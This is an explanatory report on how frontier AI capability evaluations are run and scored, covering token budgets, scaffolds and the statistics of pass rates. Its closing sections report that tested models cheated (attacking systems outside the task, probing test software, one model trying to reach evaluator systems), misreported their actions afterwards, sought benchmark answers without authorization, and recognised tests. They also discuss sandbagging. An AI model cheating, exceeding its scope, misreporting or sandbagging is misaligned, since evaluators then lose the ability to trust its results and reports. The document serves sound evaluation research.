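Until late 2025, evaluators had little reason to pay for longer runs. Models tended to lose track of what they had done or fail to recover from a mistake, so a longer run mostly added cost without making success more likely. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, found that longer runs had begun to improve success rates.

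AISI and Irregular each ran models released before and during November 2025 on some of their private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used compaction or something similar. The recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than was typical in the field, and gained more from them than older models did. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

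In AISI's tests, success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling added four points, going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens would add about 17, and another 17 would take a budget of 1 billion. This trend has to end because a pass rate can't exceed 100%, but it shows why measuring the last few difficult tasks takes so many tokens.

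Even at the 50-million limit, AISI paid only about $10 per run on average and less than $60 for the most expensive run. Irregular proposed choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. For example, ten $10 attempts with two successes give a cost per success of $50. This figure is high with a very small budget because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra money goes on runs that have already gone wrong.

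The budget at the lowest point on that curve is sensible for someone who wants the most successes for their money. It may be too low for a government that wants to know the worst a model could do, because a determined attacker might pay more.

The March study could not fully separate improvements in the models from the effects of the scaffolds, and it had too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely. It also covered only cyber tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, added tasks from other fields.

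McFadyen and colleagues tested six models, three generations each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks outside cyber security. All six used the same scaffold. Each model made five attempts per task with feedback on its answers and five without. The table shows the average improvement when the budget rose from the usual maximum in published tests to the study's limit.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain, in points |
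|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Academic questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line computer work | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software benchmarks improved little partly because some published tests already allow large budgets. AISI found that software scores rose by about 25% when the budget increased from 1 million to 10 million tokens. HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, yet a vastly larger one made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its work, for example by running a program or trying an exploit. A model giving medical advice can't check its work this way. The FrontierMath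 result is less certain than the others because it is based on only twelve problems.

For cyber security, the study reused earlier results from ten models on 71 puzzles and five models on The Last Ones. On the puzzles, all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test with a limit of 10 million would have recorded no completions, even for Mythos Preview.

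### Why a fixed cap holds newer models back more

Longer tasks generally need more tokens, so a fixed token cap cuts off attempts at the longest tasks first. This reduces the number of successes for a newer model that could have finished those tasks, but has little effect on an older model that would have failed them anyway. Newer models are also better at sustaining progress over a long run, and a small cap gives them less opportunity to do so.

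AISI estimated a recent model's time horizon, the longest task it could complete 80% of the time, at about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. For the best models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours to 14. The trend in time horizons over the past year was also around 60% steeper with the larger budget. That difference would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three, so the budget affects both how capable AI appears and how fast it appears to be improving.

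AISI estimated these horizons by fitting a curve to results across the whole suite, not by recording the longest tasks that models completed. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because no puzzle in the suite is that long. On the six puzzles of eight hours or more, Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt even with the 2.5-million cap. GPT-5.5 succeeded in every attempt on five of them with the cap, and on the sixth once AISI removed it. The cap therefore made little difference for these two models on the longest puzzles.

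A token cap will not hurt newer models more than older ones on every test. One reason is that newer models also tend to need fewer tokens for puzzles they can solve, which helps them finish within a small budget. This efficiency counteracts the other effects, but McFadyen and colleagues found that most of the improvement between generations came from solving new tasks and succeeding more consistently.

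A model already near the top score on a test has little to gain from a larger token budget. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens, while the newer checkpoint levelled off before that, at a high average number of steps. An evaluator who had chosen a suitable budget for the first checkpoint would have had to recheck it for the second.

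AISI keeps the 2.5-million cap for time horizons partly so that results stay comparable over time. It also needs the cap because, without it, the latest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon for them. The cap makes it possible to tell these models apart, but their scores then partly reflect how efficiently they work.

METR (2026), in a note on measures of model ability, suggests that a plain score is good enough if the budget is reasonable and extra spending hardly changes the result. If extra spending still brings large gains, the measure has to account for it. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the AI researcher Noam Brown similarly argues for replacing single scores with curves that plot performance against computing power. A curve would show whether one model leads at every budget or only at a very high one. It would also show whether a low-scoring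 model had stopped improving or was still improving when the budget ran out.

Such curves are expensive to produce. According to *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, AISI's full puzzle evaluation takes five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. Those 535 runs would cost about $5,000 per model at the average cost in the March study. The same analysis found that 20 runs, each cut off at 1 million tokens, were enough to tell successive generations of models apart, but that it was hard to predict which new tasks a model would be able to solve. A cheaper test can therefore show that a new model is better than the last one without showing which expert-level tasks it can now do.

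An evaluator can also divide a token budget among several shorter attempts and count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts sharing the same total budget. Splitting the budget raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath, because each attempt there needed many tokens to make progress. Newer models generally gained less from splitting, and some did better with a single long attempt. Two evaluators with the same total budget can therefore reach different conclusions about which model is ahead if they divide it differently.

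### One setup for all models or the best for each

AISI says its comparison of open and closed models probably slightly underestimates the open ones, because it made no special effort to find their best settings. If so, the true gap is a little smaller than the four to seven months it reported. To check whether the small token budget had affected the result, AISI repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens per task and its full set of 96 puzzles. Each open model still matched the same closed models.

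The main argument for giving every model the same setup is that uneven effort by the evaluator cannot decide the ranking. If a team spent two months improving a scaffold for one developer's model and two days on another's, the results would partly reflect how the team divided its time. A common setup is also easier for others to reproduce and avoids the risk of tuning each model to the test. CAISI kept scaffolds and weighted token budgets the same across models for this reason.

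But identical conditions can favor some models over others. A prompt that works well for one model may work poorly for another, and a scaffold may suit the way one developer trains its models. McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that a scaffold designed for a particular model can substantially change that model's score. The same token budget also costs more for some models than for others. AISI found that open-weight models were much cheaper to run, and an attacker could spend the savings on more attempts.

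Evaluators mix the two approaches. CAISI uses one scaffold for all models, but it ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with their developers' recommended settings, such as how much randomness to allow in the output. The International Network's guidance says that evaluators should always score answers in the same way, but that how strictly they standardise prompts and other settings depends on what they want to learn. Identical settings suit a test of how models respond to the same conditions, but finding the most each model can do may require different settings for each.

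Even when every model runs in the same setup, a rival's failure is hard to interpret, because a scaffold adapted to that model might have changed the result. An evaluator could first give every model the same test, then tune the setup for the models that failed, using separate tasks, and retest them. It would need to publish both scores, because the second would not be a fair basis for ranking.

### Logs and published settings

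When a run ends, the evaluator has a log of what the model read and wrote, the commands it issued and the results. The International Network advises evaluators to keep the full log together with the model version, the hosting provider, the exact version of the test code and all settings. It also recommends labelling each run as a trial, a tuning run or part of the final test, so that nobody mistakes one for another.

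Evaluators can use logs to find out why a model failed. On TerminalBench, 39% of the unsuccessful attempts in which models received feedback had run out of tokens, and some of these might have succeeded with a larger budget. On SWE-Bench Pro, the figure was about 1%. Almost all the other failures ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same wrong answer, which is better evidence that it could not do the task with that scaffold.

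Readers often cannot make this distinction because sources leave out the settings. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published sources, including developers' announcements, research papers and leaderboards, for the five benchmarks in their study. Of these, 42 did not give a token budget, 47 did not give a time limit and 34 did not say how many attempts the model made at each task. Some may have had no limit to report, but readers cannot tell. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on draft guidance in early 2026, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

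AISI and CAISI publish more details of their test setups than most evaluators. Their recent cyber reports generally give the token or turn limit, and CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 also specifies the scaffold, safeguards and hardware. But they do not always identify the exact model. AISI describes the second Mythos Preview checkpoint only as newer than the first, so another evaluator could not confirm that it was testing the same checkpoint.

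## How attempts become a pass rate with a margin of error

Once every run has ended in success or failure, the evaluator averages twice, first over the attempts at each task and then over the tasks:

pass rate = (1/n) × (s₁/K₁ + s₂/K₂ + … + sₙ/Kₙ)

Here n is the number of tasks, K₁ is the number of attempts at the first task, s₁ is the number of those attempts that succeeded, and so on. Pooling all the attempts gives the same answer if every task has the same number of attempts. Otherwise the two answers can differ a lot. Suppose a model succeeds in all ten attempts at an easy task and fails both attempts at a hard one. Averaging by task gives 50%, but pooling the twelve attempts gives 83%, because the easy task then counts five times as much as the hard one.

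The same thing happens when an evaluator combines sets of different sizes. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), an AISI paper on evaluation statistics, estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding items and 84% of 6,768 reasoning items correctly. Pooling the items gives about 78%, which mostly reflects reasoning, while weighting the two subjects equally gives about 66%. A separate rate for each tier, such as the one AISI gave for Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks, avoids the problem.

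### Average success, one success and unbroken success

The pass rate estimates how likely a single attempt is to succeed. Evaluators also measure how often at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, often written pass@k, and how often all k succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the first probability is 1 − (1 − p)^k and the second is p^k. For example, a model that succeeds on 30% of attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but only a 0.2% chance of succeeding on all five of five attempts.

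An attacker who can keep trying unnoticed needs only one success, whereas a company that wants software repaired without supervision needs the model to succeed every time. The single-attempt rate is the most relevant for attacks on a network with active defenders, because the first failure may give the attacker away.

A hypothetical expert tier shows how much the measures can differ. It has eight tasks, like AISI's, and the model attempts each one five times. The model always succeeds on five tasks, succeeds three times on the sixth and once on the seventh, and always fails on the eighth. The pass rate is the average of the task rates (five rates of 1, then 0.6, 0.2 and 0), which is 72.5%. The model solves 87.5% of the tasks at least once and 62.5% of them every time.

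The pass rate alone isn't enough to calculate those last two figures. Putting 72.5% into the formulas for five attempts treats every task as equally hard, and gives 99.8% for at least one success and 20% for success on all five.

*Don't Pass@k* (2025) argues for replacing pass@k with an average rate and an interval around it. In tests on competition mathematics problems, this approach produced stable rankings of models with far fewer attempts. That is a good reason to prefer the average for ranking, but a weaker one when an evaluator wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous at all. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) points out that one success in many attempts shows a qualitatively different capability from consistent failure.

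### These tasks, or tasks like them

A standard error is the typical distance between a measured rate and the rate that unlimited data would give. In large samples, a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the measured rate.

The simplest calculation for the invented tier treats its 40 attempts as independent, like 40 flips of one coin, which gives a standard error of √(0.725 × 0.275 / 40), or 7.1 percentage points. But five attempts at one puzzle are not independent. A model that fails because it doesn't understand an obscure cipher will probably fail for the same reason next time.

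Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, deals with this by treating the tasks in a test as a random sample from a much larger imaginary set. Each task then contributes one number, its average over the attempts. The eight rates in the example have a standard deviation of 41.3 points, and dividing by √8 gives a standard error of 14.6 points. With so few tasks, a 95% interval extends about 2.4 standard errors on either side of the mean, so the margin of error is about 35 points.

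*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities an evaluator might estimate. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the tasks in the test, and "generalized accuracy" is performance on all tasks of that kind. For benchmark accuracy, the only uncertainty comes from random variation between attempts at the same task. In the example, only two tasks had mixed results, so this error is about 4 points.

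| Calculation for the invented tier | Standard error | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Luck within each task only | About 4 points | How well does the model do on these eight tasks? |
| 40 independent attempts | 7.1 points | The same question, with a margin that is too wide |
| Tasks as the sampled unit | 14.6 points | How well would it do on tasks like these? |

The choice can decide whether one model appears to be ahead. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A government that tests hacking ability usually cares more about generalized accuracy than about accuracy on the eight puzzles it used. But evaluators choose puzzles to cover particular skills and risks rather than drawing them at random from all the work an expert might do. The 35-point margin covers only the uncertainty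 that random sampling would create.

### More attempts or more tasks

Miller splits the variance, which is the square of the standard error, into two parts:

variance = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task / K) / n

More attempts per task (a larger K) reduce only the second part. In the invented tier, unlimited attempts would lower the standard error from 14.6 points to about 14.1. Doubling the tasks to 16, with the same spread of results, would lower it to 10.3.

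The invented tier is an extreme case because the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails on each task. In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Going from one attempt per task to four then halves the variance, and no number of attempts can remove more than two thirds of the single-attempt variance. By this reckoning, AISI's five attempts per puzzle already give most of the available benefit, and the main limitation is that AISI has only eight expert-level tasks.

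Tasks can also be related. For instance, several questions may concern the same passage of text, and a model that misunderstands the passage will get most of them wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences that adds a term for how much results within a group vary together. This method tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, from 0.44 to 1.34. It nearly doubled the standard error on a mathematics test with each question in ten languages.

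Applying the clustered formula to the 40 attempts in the example, with each task as a group, gives 13.7 points, close to the result from the task averages. Security puzzles may also form larger groups if several depend on the same trick or vulnerable program. Outsiders cannot check this for AISI's private puzzles. Reported errors are often too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too low.

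### Small samples

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell-shaped normal curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well this works with little data. They simulated 80,000 sets of results, each with 3 to 100 questions, for models whose true success rates they had set, so they could count how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, intervals based on the normal curve that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

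The calculated margin of error is least accurate when pass rates are very low or very high. A model that fails every attempt gets a standard error of zero, as if the evaluator were certain it could never succeed. The interval for a high score can extend past 100%, as in the invented tier, where 72.5% plus 35 points is more than 107%.

For independent pass-or-fail results, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, an older formula designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval. If a model fails all ten attempts, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 28%. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which is an assumption about which success rates were plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats all rates as equally plausible, the interval for ten failures is almost the same as Wilson's.

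When the questions came in groups, only a Bayesian method that modelled the grouping gave accurate intervals at every sample size. Miller's clustered standard errors are sound for large tests but were too small when there were few questions.

This problem also affects the 4-point error in the example. Six of the eight tasks had five successes or five failures, so the formula assigns them no uncertainty. But a model with a 90% success rate on a task will succeed in all five attempts 59% of the time, so the true error for those eight tasks is probably somewhat larger than 4 points.

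### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Suppose a second model, B, attempts the same eight tasks as the first, now called A.

| Task | 1 to 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% each | 100% | 60% | 20% | 0% | 72.5% |
| Model B | 100% each | 80% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 65% |

Most of the error in the two scores comes from not knowing whether the eight tasks are unusually easy or hard, which affects both models. Treating the scores as unrelated ignores this overlap and combines their standard errors, 14.6 and 15.9 points, into a standard error of 21.6 points for the difference. A lead of 7.5 points would then mean almost nothing.

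A paired comparison removes the shared part by subtracting one model's rate from the other's on each task. The differences are 0 on five tasks and 20 points on the other three. Their average is still 7.5 points, but its standard error is only 3.7. The 95% interval runs from about −1 to 16 points, which narrowly includes a tie but excludes a large lead for B. These limits are rough, since Bowyer and colleagues found that every non-Bayesian method they tried for paired data performed badly in small samples.

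Pairing helps when both models tend to fail the same tasks. Miller shows that pairing removes a third of the variance when the correlation between two models' results is 0.5. The correlation in the invented example is much higher. A reader needs both models' results on each task to make the calculation, not just the two published percentages. Miller therefore recommends that evaluators publish the difference between models along with its standard error.

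The calculation can also be reversed to find how large a difference a test can detect. In one of Miller's examples, a test needs about 970 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. If Miller's other illustrative assumptions held for AISI's puzzles, with five attempts per task, the 70-task subset would have the same chance of detecting a difference of about 14 points, and the eight expert-level tasks a difference of about 42 points. The tests could detect smaller differences if both models did well and badly on nearly the same tasks. Even so, a gap of a few points in the expert tier is weak evidence that one developer is ahead.

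### Small counts on a cyber range

A cyber range has only one task, so the evidence is the number of times each model completes it. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if both models were equally good.

If the models were equally good, the nine successes could have fallen on any nine of the twenty attempts, and there are 167,960 ways to choose nine. In 62,120 of them, the split between the models is 3 to 6 or more uneven, in either direction, so the p value is 62,120/167,960, or 0.37. Equally good models would produce a gap at least this large in more than a third of such tests, so the counts do not show that Mythos Preview was better.

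They do not show that the models were equal either. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian comparison for small samples, partly because it gives the probability that one model is better. If all success rates were equally plausible beforehand, the 6-to-3 result implies a 90% probability that Mythos Preview had the higher true rate. Someone who already expected the two models to be similar would get a lower probability.

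A larger gap can be convincing even with ten attempts per model. UK AISI and CAISI reported 1 completion in 10 for Kimi K3 and 7 in 10 for the best closed model, which gives a p value of 0.02, below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. If the closed model had completed one fewer, the p value would have been 0.06.

The best score among several models also reflects some luck. Four publicly released closed models had completed the range, so picking the highest score makes the gap look larger than a typical comparison would. A simple correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the four comparisons, giving 0.0125, and the result no longer passes. But other evidence supports the conclusion that Kimi K3 was weaker. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never ran its own code, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. If those 20 were a single model's count, the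 p value would be below one in 100,000.

More attempts would help, but an evaluator would need about 40 with each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true pass rate of 30% from one of 60%. At up to 100 million tokens per attempt, that is as many as 4 billion tokens per model.

Fisher's test is conservative, as Bowyer and colleagues note, so it misses some real differences. It also assumes that attempts are independent, but *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek) reports that repeated evaluations of agents often vary more than independent attempts would. If something affects a whole batch of runs, such as a change in the service hosting the model, ten attempts provide less information than ten independent ones, which would make the p value too low.

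All these figures concern one network, The Last Ones. Running more attempts on it would not show how much a model's success varies between networks.

### Resampling and hierarchical models

AISI uses a hierarchical bootstrap to calculate error bars for its time horizons. The method imitates repeating the whole test with a new selection of tasks and new attempts at them. For the invented tier, a computer would draw eight tasks at random from the original eight, allowing repeats, so the impossible task might appear twice or not at all. It would then draw five results at random from each selected task's original five, again allowing repeats, and calculate a new pass rate.

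AISI repeats its version of this 1,000 times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of results. For the invented tier, the range would run from a little over 40% to 100%. This range cannot go past 100%, unlike an interval based on the normal curve.

*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) warns that resampling only the attempts, and not the tasks, greatly understates the uncertainty. Even a bootstrap that resamples both can only reuse results the evaluator already has, so five successes out of five remain five out of five in every resample. Bowyer and colleagues found that both ordinary bootstrap intervals and normal-curve intervals were too narrow in small samples.

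HiBayES, which AISI also publishes as free software, instead builds a statistical model in which each attempt's probability of success depends on features such as the AI model, the subject and the task. The software estimates all these effects together and assumes that related groups come from a common distribution, so results from one group inform the estimates for others. Statisticians call this partial pooling. If a model fails all five attempts at one task but does well on similar ones, the estimate for that task will be low, but not zero. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the method especially for tests with fewer than 20 data points, where conventional formulas are least reliable.

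The result is a range of plausible success rates, with a probability for each part of the range. This is useful when a safety policy has a threshold. Luettgau and colleagues give the example of a developer that becomes concerned once a model gets 25% of a test right. Scores of 24.9% and 25.1% call for much the same response, but fall on opposite sides of a simple threshold. With HiBayES, the developer could estimate the probability that the true rate exceeds 25%.

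Luettgau and colleagues also propose rules for comparing two models by their 95% intervals. If the intervals do not overlap, the models differ. If they partly overlap, the result is inconclusive. If one lies entirely inside the other, the models are equivalent. The last rule can mislead when one model has little data, because an interval as wide as 10 to 90% contains almost any precise estimate. It is safer to estimate the difference between the models and call them equivalent only if the whole interval for that difference is close to zero. Pilditch does this in a test of early stopping, with a limit of two percentage points.

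Critics of Bayesian methods object that the analyst has to choose the prior. Luettgau and colleagues reply that others can see and challenge this choice. That is true, but with only eight tasks, the choice may noticeably affect the answer. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared four methods on question sets and a test of agents. On the agent test, hierarchical Bayesian models gave estimates of how much extra reasoning helped that were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that accounted for grouping. But a stable estimate can still have an interval that is too narrow. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals from a hierarchical Bayesian model contained the true value about 80% of the time instead of the intended 94%.

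Keller and colleagues applied similar statistical models, called generalized linear mixed models, to results from 22 frontier AI models on three question sets. When their assumptions held, the statistical models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did. They also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The AI models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning puzzles, but results on the puzzles about data in tables varied more between questions, and less between attempts at the same question, than results on the puzzles about logical fallacies. An evaluator with extra money should spend it on new questions for the table puzzles and on more attempts per question for the fallacy puzzles.

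These statistical models also estimate how difficult each question was for the AI models. Item response theory takes this idea further. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the estimated difficulty was only weakly related to the difficulty the question writers had assigned. As with AISI's tiers, either different tasks are hard for models than for people, or the human ratings were wrong.

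Better statistics can also show that a test gives little evidence of differences between models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) applied Bayesian methods to several agent leaderboards, which rank models by their scores. On several benchmarks, the results were consistent with no real difference between the models.

### Deciding when to stop

Evaluators usually fix the number of attempts in advance, so they may keep repeating tasks whose results are already clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free tool that checks results during a test to determine when to stop, both for repeated attempts at one task and for a whole group of tasks. It stops when the interval around the estimate is narrow enough, or when further runs barely narrow it.

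Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, combining three kinds of scoring with low, middling and high performance. Each test had about 200 items, with ten attempts at each. With a target interval five percentage points wide, the tool would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the planned runs. The final scores changed by 0.6 points on average and by at most 2.2. The tool would have skipped the smallest share of runs for middling scores, because each result is hardest to predict there.

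Stopping early is riskiest when success is rare, because the evaluator may stop before the first success. When the measured rate is below 1%, optstop therefore treats the interval as five times wider than it is, so it stops later. None of the nine main tests triggered this rule, but Pilditch checked it separately.

All nine tests used questions or writing exercises, so they are limited evidence of how well optstop would work on long hacking tasks. Optstop would also save few attempts in a tier of eight tasks with five attempts each. Five successes out of five are consistent with a true rate as low as 57%, so even the easiest tasks would not yet have a precise estimate. For the tier as a whole, no number of attempts would narrow the interval for similar tasks to five points. But AISI notes that skipping even a few runs can save a lot when each one is long and expensive.

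An evaluator who only wants to know which of two models is better could use a different stopping rule. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, by Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, recommends sequential testing, a method for checking results as they come in. Fisher's test does not account for repeated checks, so an evaluator who recalculated its p value after every attempt and stopped as soon as it fell below 0.05 would find false differences more often than the threshold implies.

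## What can make a pass rate wrong

A margin of error accounts for luck in the choice of tasks and in the attempts, but not for a model that reaches the answer by breaking the rules or refuses to try. Running more attempts does not remove these errors, because the same fault affects the new attempts. In a comparison between developers, they matter most when they affect one developer's models more than another's.

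### Cheating

A program that checks flags gives a model full marks even if the model got the flag by a forbidden method. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, measured how often models try such methods.

AISI counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or against the rules, and the model uses it as a shortcut to the goal that the task should not allow. For example, a model asked to break into a target in a security puzzle is cheating if it breaks into the software that runs the test. An action can count as cheating even if the model did not mean to deceive anyone.

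The study covered five frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and AISI did not prompt any of them to cheat. An AI monitor read the full record of each run and labelled both the whole run and individual actions. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how many cases it missed by testing it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. The monitor probably still misses some cases, so AISI treats its rates as minimums.

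All five models tried to cheat in some of their runs. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates, each based on 475 runs.

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 67 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 60 | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 54 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 43 | 9.1% |
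| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 37 | 7.8% |

More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI thinks the way a developer trains a model has a large influence on how often it cheats. The table fits that explanation, since all three OpenAI models have higher rates than both Anthropic models. But GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 differ by only 11 runs, which could easily be chance.

Models commonly searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, or probed the test software for the answer. Some tried more than one method in a single run. In the most extreme case, AISI had accidentally made the task impossible to solve. The model eventually tried to reach AISI's own test systems from an outside service, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have worked against less secure systems.

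Asking the models afterwards was not a reliable check. They did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they called it wrong less than half the time. They often admitted the action but said the rules allowed it, which AISI thinks may sometimes have been a genuine misunderstanding.

The models' written reasoning was not a reliable guide to whether they had cheated either. It often did not mention the cheating, and in some runs a model considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it anyway. This part of the study leaves out GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because AISI could not see their full reasoning.

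The rates include both successful and failed attempts to cheat. AISI's staff also read the records behind its published capability results, and AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, none of the successes in them came from undetected cheating. If every attempt in the table had worked unnoticed, in a run that would otherwise have failed, GPT-5.4's pass rate on those tasks would be 14.1 percentage points too high and Mythos Preview's 7.8 points too high. The comparison between them would then be off by about six points, which could create or hide a small lead but not reverse a large one.

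AISI warns that cheating can invalidate a result, and reports that it significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Checking an agent's work manually takes time that evaluators may not have before a release. To speed this up, AISI has released Transect, a free tool that helps evaluators follow the work and decide which parts to examine closely.

An evaluator who catches a model cheating still has to decide how to score the run. Counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability if it could have solved the task properly, while leaving it out may overstate that ability if the model cheats mainly on tasks it cannot solve.

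### Leaked answers

Training data that contains a task's solution can also raise a model's score, even if the model breaks no rule. This may not be visible in the log, since a model that reproduces a memorized solution can issue the same commands as one that works it out. One check is to compare the model's scores on old public tasks with its scores on new tasks of similar difficulty that nobody had published when its training data was collected. If the model does much better on the old tasks, its training data probably included some of the answers.

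Models with internet access can also look for answers during the test. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a security incident involving GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model during a cyber benchmark called ExploitGym. According to Paubox's *AI Safety Institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization*, the models had sought information related to the benchmark at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data.

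Leaks may explain some of the recent scores on ExploitBench, whose 41 browser flaws are all publicly known. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, and some of that score could come from memory. But OpenAI also reported that Astra, without human help, found exploitable flaws in browsers and operating systems that nobody had known about, which a leak cannot explain.

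The risk of leaks is the main argument for private tests such as AISI's, but outsiders cannot check private tests for mistakes. AISI's impossible task was one such mistake, and some prompts in a cyber test it ran in July 2026 were also faulty. The public learned of both because AISI disclosed them, each time after a security alert. Zero Energy, the network in the December test, also had a configuration fault. Sharing tasks with another institute lets a second group look for faults while keeping the answers private.

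Testing a closed-weight model also exposes private tasks to its developer. The evaluator has to send each task to the developer's servers, and then depends on the developer not to train on it.

### Refusals

Refusals count as failures in a pass rate. If a model that can solve 70% of a set of tasks refuses one attempt in ten, regardless of difficulty, it will score 63%. A reader who sees only the score would underestimate what the model can do.

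Open refusals are easy to find in the logs, and an evaluator can replace them with new attempts, as AISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. This works well when refusals are occasional, because a model that refuses 30% of the time at random will refuse four times in a row less than 1% of the time. It does not work if the model always refuses a particular kind of task. The evaluator also has to avoid repeating attempts that failed without a refusal, because that would give the model more chances than other models get.

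Soft refusals are harder to find, because the model appears to take on the task but makes only a partial or evasive effort. An automatic search for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would miss them. *White Box Control at UK AISI* reports that AISI found some when it reviewed data from its own past tests.

Refusals may become a larger source of error as developers train models to resist misuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the increase to new training techniques. The effects of this training remain when the classifiers around a model are switched off, so a newer model could score lower than an older one just because it refuses more. That did not happen on Zero Energy, where AISI tested Astra with its cyber safeguards disabled.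 For other models, an evaluator can report the refusal rate next to the pass rate, or ask the developer for a version with less refusal training.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for it in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model. They found that linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, could separate test prompts from real-use prompts. The probes also correctly identified existing safety tests as tests. The model therefore has some internal representation of the difference, but this does not show that it behaves differently as a result.

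An agent can also find clues in its surroundings. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

The main concern for capability tests is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. A model might do this because a high score could lead its developer to restrict it. O'Brien writes in *Evaluation Awareness* that OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator Apollo Research have shown that frontier models can reliably distinguish tests from real use, and that some reason about how to respond strategically. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of December 2025* notes that models can adjust their performance to resemble that of a weaker system, so a sandbagged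 score may look ordinary.

AISI searched its past test data on many models and tasks for overt signs of sandbagging and found none, though it did find some cases of evaluation awareness. This is reassuring about crude sandbagging, but a model that imitated a weaker one well would leave no overt signs, and the search predates the models of 2026. In December 2025 AISI published a comparison of ten ways to detect sandbagging, using an exercise in which one team prepared models that hid their abilities and another tried to identify them.

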